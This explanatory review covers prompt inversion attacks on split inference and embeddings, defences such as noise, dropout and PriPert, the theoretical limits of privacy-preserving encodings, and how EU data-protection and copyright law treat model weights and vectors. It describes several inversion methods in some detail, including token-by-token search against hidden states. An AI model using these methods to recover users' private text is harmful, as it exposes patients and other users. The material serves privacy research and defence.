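The server learns about the prompt only through $h$, which is therefore the bottleneck where a defence can act.

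Without a defence, splitting the model hides almost none of the input from a server that has the weights. When the device ran the first five layers of Qwen3-30B, a gradient search by Fan and colleagues recovered more than 99 per cent of the tokens in patients' questions to doctors. Running more layers on the device helps somewhat. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple trained attack recovered about 59 per cent of tokens when the device ran two layers and about 35 per cent when it ran eight. The test set had only 221 examples, and stronger attacks would recover more.

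If the device and the server also train the model together, the server sends back gradients, which also leak information about the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and attacked 256 short Wikipedia passages. Also giving the attacker the gradients raised the share of tokens recovered only from 94.2 to 97.4 per cent, but it raised the share of passages recovered without error from 13.7 to 37.8 per cent. A defence that changes only the outgoing hidden states would not stop the leak through gradients.

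### Two ways to state the goal

Suppose the clinic's device sends a server a vector $Z$ computed from a note $X$, so that the server can predict $U$, whether the case is urgent. The note also reveals a sensitive attribute $S$, such as a diagnosis. Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Leakage*, compare two objectives for choosing the encoding. With a constant $\lambda$ to balance its two aims, the privacy funnel is

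$$\max_{P(Z \mid X)} \; I(X;Z) - \lambda\, I(S;Z),$$

and the information bottleneck is

$$\max_{P(Z \mid X)} \; I(U;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

In the privacy funnel, the benefit is $I(X;Z)$, the information about the note that reaches the server, and $I(S;Z)$ is the information leaked about the diagnosis. In the information bottleneck, only $I(U;Z)$, the information about urgency, counts as a benefit, and $I(X;Z)$ is penalized. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per bit. At $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty, so the device can send the whole note. At $\beta = 1$ it gains nothing by sending anything, because $Z$ cannot contain more information about urgency than about the note.

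To use the funnel, a developer has to name the sensitive attribute in advance, and may name the wrong one. Atashin and colleagues give the example of a developer who hides gender from an attacker who wants to know a person's identity or mood. When $S$ is unknown, the developer cannot compute $I(S;Z)$, but can still limit it through the identity

$$I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z \mid S).$$

The last term depends on the unknown attribute but is never negative, so $I(X;Z)$ is an upper limit on the leak about any attribute of the note. Atashin and colleagues use the information bottleneck for this reason. But the limit is crude, because a vector with only one bit of information about the note can still disclose whether the patient has a diagnosis that half the patients have.

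Atashin and colleagues also expect more leakage when the task has more possible answers, because the vector has to preserve finer distinctions between inputs. This is a serious problem for language models, whose task is to write whatever the user asks for. If Maria Keller's doctor asks the model to correct the spelling in her note, the server needs nearly every word.

Developers cannot calculate $I(X;Z)$ exactly for a neural network, so they train the network to reduce an upper bound on it. The encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, and the device sends a random draw from the resulting distributions. Training penalises the encoder when these distributions differ from a standard bell curve, which is the same for every note. This form of compression therefore works partly by adding noise.

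### How much noise stops an exact match

A developer can also add noise to a model's hidden states after training. Noise smaller than half the distance between neighbouring hidden states cannot stop SIPIT, the token-by-token search, and even much larger noise may not stop it.

Suppose two candidate tokens would produce hidden states a distance $\Delta$ apart, and the device adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number. An attacker who picks the closer candidate is wrong with probability

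$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the noise along the line between the two states matters, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however many dimensions there are.

For a vector of 4,096 numbers with $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a length of about 6.4, more than six times the gap, yet the chance that the attacker prefers a particular rival is about three in ten million. Even with 100,000 rivals at that distance, the attacker would choose the wrong token less than 3 per cent of the time. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the chance of preferring a single rival rises to 16 per cent, but the server's layers then have to work with noise 32 times as long as the gap.

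Fan and colleagues derive a condition for defeating attackers who recover an embedding and then look up the nearest token. Let $d$ be the distance from the true token's embedding to its closest neighbour, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which the device's layers can magnify a change. A change of size $\mu$ in the hidden states then moves the recovered embedding by at least $\mu / C$. Fan and colleagues conclude that the lookup must fail once $\mu > Cd/2$, but this does not follow. A shift of more than $d/2$ makes a wrong answer possible, but the lookup fails only if the recovered embedding is closer to another token's embedding than to the true one. The condition still suggests why medical questions are harder to protect than general ones. Technical terms tend to have isolated embeddings, so a word such as "lithium" takes more noise to hide than a common word.

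### What four defences cost the model

Dong and colleagues tested several defences on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. They used their translation attack, trained on general instructions, to recover mental-health questions. They measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Defence | Effect on MMLU score | Effect on the attack |
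|---|---|---|
| Quantisation: rounding the weights to 4 bits | Slight loss | Almost none |
| Dropout: setting at least 70% of the hidden state's numbers to zero at random | Close to guessing | Similarity to the original still above 70 out of 100 |
| Gaussian noise in the input embeddings, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Below 40% | Almost none |
| The same, $\sigma = 0.05$ or $0.1$ | Down to guessing | Attack fails |
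| Laplace noise in the hidden states, $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ | Mild loss | Almost none |

None of the defences stopped the attack without also making the model useless. Dong and colleagues explain that the server's layers need meaningful values to continue the computation, and an attacker can use those same values. The Laplace noise formally provides differential privacy, but at an $\varepsilon$ of 5,000 the guarantee is meaningless because it allows an attacker's chances to rise by a factor of up to $e^{5000}$.

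The similarity score measures meaning, not exact wording, so a score of 70 does not mean the attacker has recovered the exact text. When Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama 3 with another method, the text they recovered scored 72 on similarity but only 43 on token F1. Under heavy dropout, an attacker might therefore learn what Keller's note is about but not the name of her drug.

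Token Basis Selection, a gradient search, recovers long prompts almost perfectly when there is no defence, but it recovered nothing meaningful under even the weakest Laplace noise tested. A developer who tried only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked. *DeepInvert* (2026) likewise finds that trained inversion networks withstand noise better than searches that adjust embeddings directly.

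*DeepInvert* also shows that the same noise setting can protect one model much better than another. A defence called DPNR, with $\varepsilon$ set to 15, added noise with an average size of 0.056 to each number in the hidden states. The hidden states of Llama 3 8B were about 6.5 times as large as the noise, while those of Qwen3.5-27B were only about 1.5 times as large, and the attack did worse on the Qwen model. A developer therefore has to test each model separately.

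Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer hidden states as no less sensitive than the original text. They suggest that adding noise could weaken their attack but would also reduce quality.

### Choosing which numbers to remove

Much of the random noise added to hidden states falls in directions that do not hinder an attacker. PriPert, a defence by Fan and colleagues, estimates how changes to the hidden states would affect an attacker who works backwards through the device's layers. It then sets a chosen share of the hidden-state values to zero, selecting them to make the attacker's error as large as possible.

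Fan and colleagues compared PriPert with random noise and with setting the smallest numbers to zero. The table shows their results on patients' questions with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the last column gives the average.

| Defence | Strength | Tokens recovered | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 90.8% | 2.10 |
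| Gaussian noise | 1 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Smallest numbers set to zero | 50% | 91.2% | 1.89 |
| Smallest numbers set to zero | 90% | 28.9% | 0.58 |
| PriPert | 50% | 36.3% | 2.17 |
| PriPert | 90% | 4.4% | 1.52 |

Against this attack, PriPert offers a much better trade-off than the other two defences. The average score makes the strongest setting look better than it is because clarity and style count towards it. At 90 per cent, PriPert's answers scored 1.32 for accuracy and 0.46 for completeness, which is too low for medical advice.

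The larger doubt is whether the attack fully adapts to PriPert. Fan and colleagues argue that it already adapts because it compares hidden states by cosine distance, which they say ignores zeros. That is only partly true, because even the true prompt's hidden states lack zeros in the same places and so cannot match perfectly. A better-informed attacker would compare only the values that PriPert did not set to zero.

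PriPert does not alter the numbers it keeps, so an attacker with the weights could test one token at a time, as SIPIT does, and keep the token that reproduces those numbers exactly. This should recover most prompts even with half of the numbers missing. Fan and colleagues tested PriPert against three other published attacks, but not against SIPIT. They did test SIPIT against Gaussian noise of 0.1 on Qwen3-8B, using prompts cut to a tenth of their length. It still scored about 91 out of 100 for token recovery, compared with nearly 100 without noise.

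### Attackers who know the defence

Politis and Pappas measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how a device compresses its hidden states. They reduced each GPT-2 hidden state from 768 numbers to 64, 128 or 256 by keeping the directions in which hidden states vary most. Their attacker searched for embeddings that would produce the observed message when passed through the device's layers and the compressor. The attacker recovered 19 to 67 per cent of the tokens, depending on the layer where they split the model.

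Another defence, in which the device used a fixed random projection to reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, appeared much stronger. The attack recovered less than 1 per cent of the tokens, compared with about 5 per cent for always guessing the most common token. But this attacker did not know about the projection, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who did. The projection also largely prevented the model from learning. After 500 training steps, the model's loss was between 7.4 and 7.8, compared with about 4.4 without the defence.

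The choice of measure can also hide a leak. In a defence called secret mixup, the device blends each hidden state with one from an earlier batch, in a ratio of three to one, and keeps the choice secret. Politis and Pappas recovered at most 1.5 per cent of passages exactly, but they recovered 48 to 66 per cent of the names and at least 94 per cent of the numbers, such as dates and quantities. A copy of Keller's note with a few wrong words could still contain her name and age.

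### A claim of irreversible compression

Samuelson (2026), who works for the company Integrated Quantum Technologies, claims much stronger protection in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*. Samuelson proposes that the data owner run an encoder that reduces each record to a few numbers chosen for one prediction task, and that only those numbers leave the owner's systems. Samuelson says this makes inversion "logically impossible" and does not reduce accuracy.

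In one experiment, the encoder reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to two numbers. A logistic regression identified 98.6 per cent of the digits from these, compared with 92.4 per cent from the raw images and 91.8 per cent when trained with differential privacy. The comparison favours the encoder because it is itself a convolutional neural network trained to recognise the digits. A fair baseline would be a similar network trained on the raw images.

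Samuelson simulated several attacks, including attempts to reconstruct the input. Such an encoder resists reconstruction best, because a vector of two numbers cannot describe every detail of an image. That does not protect someone whose attacker wants only a single attribute. Training also pulls the vectors for each digit into a tight cluster, so they reveal the digit by design. If a clinic used the encoder to predict bipolar disorder, anyone with the vectors and a few labelled examples could probably infer the diagnosis.

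An encoding can also be impossible to invert in general but still reveal which record in a list produced it. Two 32-bit numbers have about $10^{19}$ possible combinations, enough to give each of the 70,000 images in the collection its own code. An attacker who obtained the encoder could run candidate images through it and look for a match. Samuelson's design prevents this by keeping the encoder on the owner's systems, but only as long as nobody steals or copies it.

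### A useful vector must leak something else

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that in many cases even a better encoder could not reveal only the answer to its task. The title comes from a rule in computer security that every program should have only the access it needs for its job.

Let $Y$ be the correct answer to the task, called the label. Anyone who receives the label can infer whatever correlates with it. If the task is to decide whether a patient needs regular lithium tests, a yes reveals that the patient takes lithium. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage, and measure it by how often the best possible attacker correctly guesses an attribute $S$ from $Y$ alone. In their experiments on photographs of faces, a label for attractiveness revealed some information about the person's gender.

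Since no useful service can avoid fundamental leakage, their definition limits only what the vector $Z$ adds to it. A vector satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $S$,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Y \text{ alone}]} \le 2^{\gamma}.$$

They measure usefulness in the same way, by how much the vector improves guesses of the label:

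$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ from } Z]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ without } Z]}.$$

The theorem assumes that labels are uncertain, so that every possible text has some chance of receiving every label. This is realistic when doctors can disagree about whether a case is urgent. Under this assumption, if the vector satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$, its usefulness cannot exceed $2^{\gamma}$ either. The proof relies on maximal leakage, which is the most that $Z$ can help an attacker guess any attribute of the text $X$:

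$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 \sum_z \max_x P(z \mid x).$$

1. The label depends on the text, so $Z$ cannot improve guesses of the label by a factor of more than $2^{\mathcal{L}}$.
2. Because any text could have received any label, knowing the label does not rule out any text. Stadler and colleagues show that the maximal leakage is therefore the same for an attacker who already knows the label.
3. The least-privilege principle limits that leakage to $\gamma$, so it limits the usefulness of $Z$ to $2^{\gamma}$.

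Suppose half of a clinic's cases are urgent, and a server can identify them from the vector with 90 per cent accuracy. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the vector improves accuracy by a factor of $0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8$. The vector must then raise an attacker's success at inferring some attribute, beyond what the label reveals, by a factor of at least 1.8. To keep that factor below 1.1 for every attribute, the clinic would have to limit the server's accuracy to no more than 55 per cent.

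The result does not apply when the label is a fixed function of the text. If a written rule determined urgency, the device could apply the rule and send only the answer, which reveals nothing beyond the label. But the device would then have done the whole task, and the clinic would not need the server.

### Which attribute, and which attacker?

The theorem does not specify which attribute leaks, and it may be one that nobody cares about. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 equally likely notes. Doctors would label each note in one half urgent nine times in ten, and each note in the other half one time in ten. The device sends a single bit indicating which half a note belongs to. This bit predicts the label with 90 per cent accuracy, so by the theorem some attribute must leak by a factor of at least 1.8.

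The note's identity does not leak enough to be that attribute. An attacker who knows the label can name the right note with a probability of 1.8 in 1,000, and the extra bit raises this only to 2 in 1,000. To get an attribute that leaks enough, one has to construct it by pairing each note with a tag. The tag is a random number from 1 to 9 if the note's label is the usual one for its half, and 1 otherwise. An attacker who knows only the label then faces 5,000 equally likely combinations of note and tag. The bit doubles the chance of guessing the right one, from 1 in 5,000 to 2 in 5,000. This is consistent with the theorem, but the risk to patients is small.

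In real data, the leaking attributes can be more ordinary. Stadler and colleagues trained image classifiers on 12 different tasks using 13,143 photographs of faces. Their attacker had labels for a fifth of the photographs and used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. For every task, the vector improved guesses of at least one other attribute more than it improved guesses of the label. For example, a classifier trained to recognise smiles revealed whether a person was white. When the researchers used adversarial training to hide the attribute that leaked most, another exceeded the limit. They found similar leaks in records of hospital stays in Texas. These models were small, but the attackers needed no unusual skill or computing power.

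The theorem does not cover attackers with limited computing power, because it measures leakage to an attacker who always makes the best possible guess. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a definition restricted to attributes an attacker could identify efficiently might allow a better trade-off, but leave this to future work. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can read. This does not contradict the theorem, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could still break the encryption.

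Encryption of this kind still requires much more data and computation. Samuelson cites an early system in which a 784-byte image grew to about 367 megabytes, or to 92 kilobytes per image if 4,096 images were encrypted together. Dong and colleagues consider the computation too slow for deployed language models and recommend confidential virtual machines instead, which use processor features to shield data from the server's operator. The server's layers then receive the original hidden states, so the model loses no accuracy, but the user must trust the hardware.

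## What the results mean for data protection and copyright

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation in charge of the data or by anyone else. EU courts disregard means that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The legal test therefore covers only attackers with limited means, as does much of the research.

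If a hospital's model contains Maria Keller's personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to use the model, and she may be able to demand erasure. If the vectors computed from her note are anonymous, a company can store and share them freely.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not contain personal data. A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records only numerical relationships between such fragments, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". The commissioner holds that these fragments and relationships do not point to a particular person or their property, as an IP address or a vehicle identification number does, so what an attacker could do with them does not affect the conclusion.

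This argument would also imply that a medical record saved as a text file relates to no one, because a computer stores the file as numbers for single characters, none of which relates to anyone. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words, and relationships between common fragments can explain this only if they are specific enough to amount to the book. The commissioner is right that nobody can reconstruct a whole training set from a model, but Keller's concern is only that someone can recover her note.

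The commissioner's second argument does concern the attacker's means. The commissioner argues that an output may match training text by chance, that attacks take expertise, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of one attack at about $200, but the commissioner objects that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results. These points are fair for a chat service but much weaker for a model with public weights, which has no safeguards to bypass. An attacker also doesn't need nine terabytes of text to check a phone number, because they can call it.

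In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights look nothing like the original. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

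- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

When authorities judge whether a model is anonymous, the EDPB wants them to weigh the type of training data, how the developer releases the model, what else an attacker may know, the cost and time of an attack, and the available technology. Authorities may require tougher tests for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. A model built to give out facts about people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

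Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so an average leak rate cannot establish that a model is anonymous. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the notes of 50,000 patients and finds that outsiders could extract the notes of one patient in 10,000. Five people are exposed, so the model is not anonymous. A differential privacy bound fits the legal test better because it covers every record, if it protects all of a patient's notes rather than just one sequence of tokens.

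The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Keller's note may be too improbable to extract with a realistic number of queries, but someone with the weights and most of the note could test candidate names for her drug. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. On that view, the same model might contain Keller's personal data for a relative who knows half the note but not for a stranger.

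### What counts as learning something about a person

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, bring the legal test closer to the experiments. Data are anonymous under the guidelines if no one could isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about the person. If any of these is possible, the data need further analysis. The guidelines treat AI models as data to which the inference test can apply, since someone can prompt a model with what they know about a person to learn more.

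One way to apply the inference test is to compare results produced with and without the person's record. If a model trained without Keller's notes would support the same guess that she has bipolar disorder, the guess comes from general knowledge about lithium patients and does not make the model personal data. Differential privacy relies on a similar comparison. Jayaraman and Evans, by contrast, count better guesses as a privacy risk whether or not the person's record was in the data. The guess itself is still personal data once someone makes it about Keller.

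The draft also gives the example of an attacker who estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, gets only one right, and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful inference. An insurer with a thousand plausible sentences about Keller, one of them genuine, would be in much the same position. But a correct result about a single person does count if the attacker can tell that it is right.

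### Stored embeddings and hidden states

The technical case for treating hidden states as personal data is stronger than the case for weights. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always give different hidden states, and recovered prompts exactly from the states at every position. The Hamburg commissioner's own reasoning also supports treating these states as personal data. The commissioner distinguishes weights from encrypted text because encryption gives each text its own coded version, from which a key can fully restore the text. Hidden states have the same property, with the weights as the key, and anyone can obtain the weights of an open model.

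Someone who recovers a text may still be unable to identify the person in it, however, and here the law depends on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court considered comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body handling the bank's failure, had passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so linking them to their authors required additional information. Some of the authors complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

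According to *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient cannot identify the people the data relate to, the data may be anonymous for the recipient but personal for the sender. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which sent the data, still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. A clinic that plans to send vectors to another company would likewise have to tell its patients, even if the company could never identify them.

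The judgment concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR. If a company processes data on a clinic's instructions, the clinic's ability to identify patients determines whether the data is personal for both of them. If a recipient sets its own purposes, the answer depends on its own means of identifying patients, which include hiring a specialist or passing the data to someone better equipped. The table applies these rules to vectors computed from clinical notes.

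| Who holds the vectors | What they could do | Probable status for them |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Look up the original note | Personal data |
| A company that hosts the clinic's search index on its instructions | Possibly nothing on its own | Personal data, because the clinic can identify patients |
| An independent server operator with the weights and a hidden state for every token | Recover the text | Personal data if the text identifies someone |
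| An independent institute with one embedding per note and access to the embedding model | Recover part of the text and test candidate notes | Depends on the text and on what else the institute can find out |
| The same institute, if the clinic anonymised the notes before embedding them | Recover anonymised text | Probably anonymous |

The last row follows from the data processing inequality, if we ignore what the model's weights add. A clinic that wants to share vectors should therefore anonymise the notes before embedding them, rather than rely on the embedding to do it. Removing names may not be enough. A note about a 52-year-old bus driver on lithium could identify Keller to a colleague, and the EDPB warns that detailed records of individuals are the easiest to re-identify.

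Embeddings would probably fail the draft's test for isolated records, because two different notes will hardly ever have the same vector. The clinic would then have to show that nobody with access could connect a vector to a patient. Pointing out that inversion takes skill would not be enough. The EDPB says that most known re-identification techniques run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, and it expects AI agents to further reduce the resources they need. A company could already easily carry out the inversion attack that Elaasar and Lopes trained on OpenAI's embeddings.

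### Deletion, access and logs

On the Hamburg view, Keller could ask the hospital to correct or erase her data in a chatbot's input and output, but not in the model, so a filter that blocks her phone number might be enough. On the EDPB's view, the GDPR applies to the model if someone could reasonably extract her data from it, so her right to erasure could extend to the weights. The EDPB also tells authorities to consider attackers with direct access to the model. A filter may therefore help if the weights stay on the hospital's servers, but not if the hospital publishes them.

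A hospital that accepts a deletion request has no cheap and reliable way to carry it out. Many unlearning methods hide information instead of removing it, retraining is expensive, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, credits the board with admitting that models cannot easily unlearn, but objects that its requirements do not always reflect this. The draft (EDPB, 2026) lists limits on memorisation among the relevant measures during development. For a hospital, that means leaving out records it does not need, removing duplicates and training with noise, all before anyone asks for deletion.

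How much a model leaks also affects organisations that buy it. The Hamburg commissioner says that a developer's unlawful use of personal data in training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model. The EDPB agrees where the model is anonymous, even if the organisation using it later processes new personal data. If the model still holds personal data, an organisation such as a hospital should check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully before deploying the model.

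Deleting a vector is much easier than removing text from weights. When a clinic deletes Keller's note, it should also delete the note's embedding from the search index, the backups and any copies it has shared. Until then, the index needs the same access controls as the notes. Under the draft guidelines, good security can leave outsiders with no reasonable means of reaching the data, but people with authorised access must still be considered. Encryption protects only against those who cannot get the key or break the encryption. A contract that forbids inversion is useful but does not have the force of a legal ban, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone.

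If someone steals the index, the clinic has to reassess whether the thief could identify patients, and may have to report the theft to the authorities and the patients. Reporting only that "numerical data" had leaked would be a mistake.

Logs of hidden states need even more care. Engineers may save them to find faults or monitor for misuse, often on the same systems that hold the weights. If the log has a state for every token, the company has what it needs to recover the prompts. A service that deletes its users' messages after 30 days but keeps these logs for a year has in effect kept the messages for a year. Keeping only the last token's state makes recovery harder, but anyone with the weights can still test a suspected prompt against it.

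These rules are not settled. The anonymisation guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). EU governments are also negotiating changes to the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, but still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament.

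### Is a memorised work a copy?

Courts have ruled on memorisation more directly in copyright cases. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich decided a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, over the lyrics of nine songs. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court found that both storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in its output infringed copyright. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the output and ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. They concluded that the model's parameters embodied the lyrics.

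The ruling does not directly affect the GDPR, but it contradicts the Hamburg commissioner's premise that weights hold only abstract patterns. Förster (2026), a German law professor, notes that some legal scholars support treating memorisation as reproduction. The judgment is not final. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the same court largely ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. The Munich judges had declined to refer the OpenAI case to the EU's Court of Justice, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case already before that court raises related questions.

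An English court reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025, when it held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, so they do not directly conflict. US courts have not yet decided this question.

US law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised a work fits this definition, just as a compressed file does, even though neither is readable without software. Cooper later wrote *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* with the copyright scholar Mark Lemley, who has represented several AI developers in court. They expect US courts to find a copy only where the work is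 easy to extract. They call that result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law.

Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only about an eighth of the book is extractable word for word within a realistic query budget. Most of the book could therefore count as copied if holding the text in the weights is enough, but the share would be far smaller if extraction has to be easy. In that case, it would depend on how many attempts a court considers reasonable.

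Claimants who rely on extraction would need to show what it cost. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) reports that prospective plaintiffs have asked about using the results of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in court. That study sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book, generating about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and pooled the matches. It did not report the cost, which Cooper considers a weakness in its copyright claims, along with the short matches and revealing prompts.
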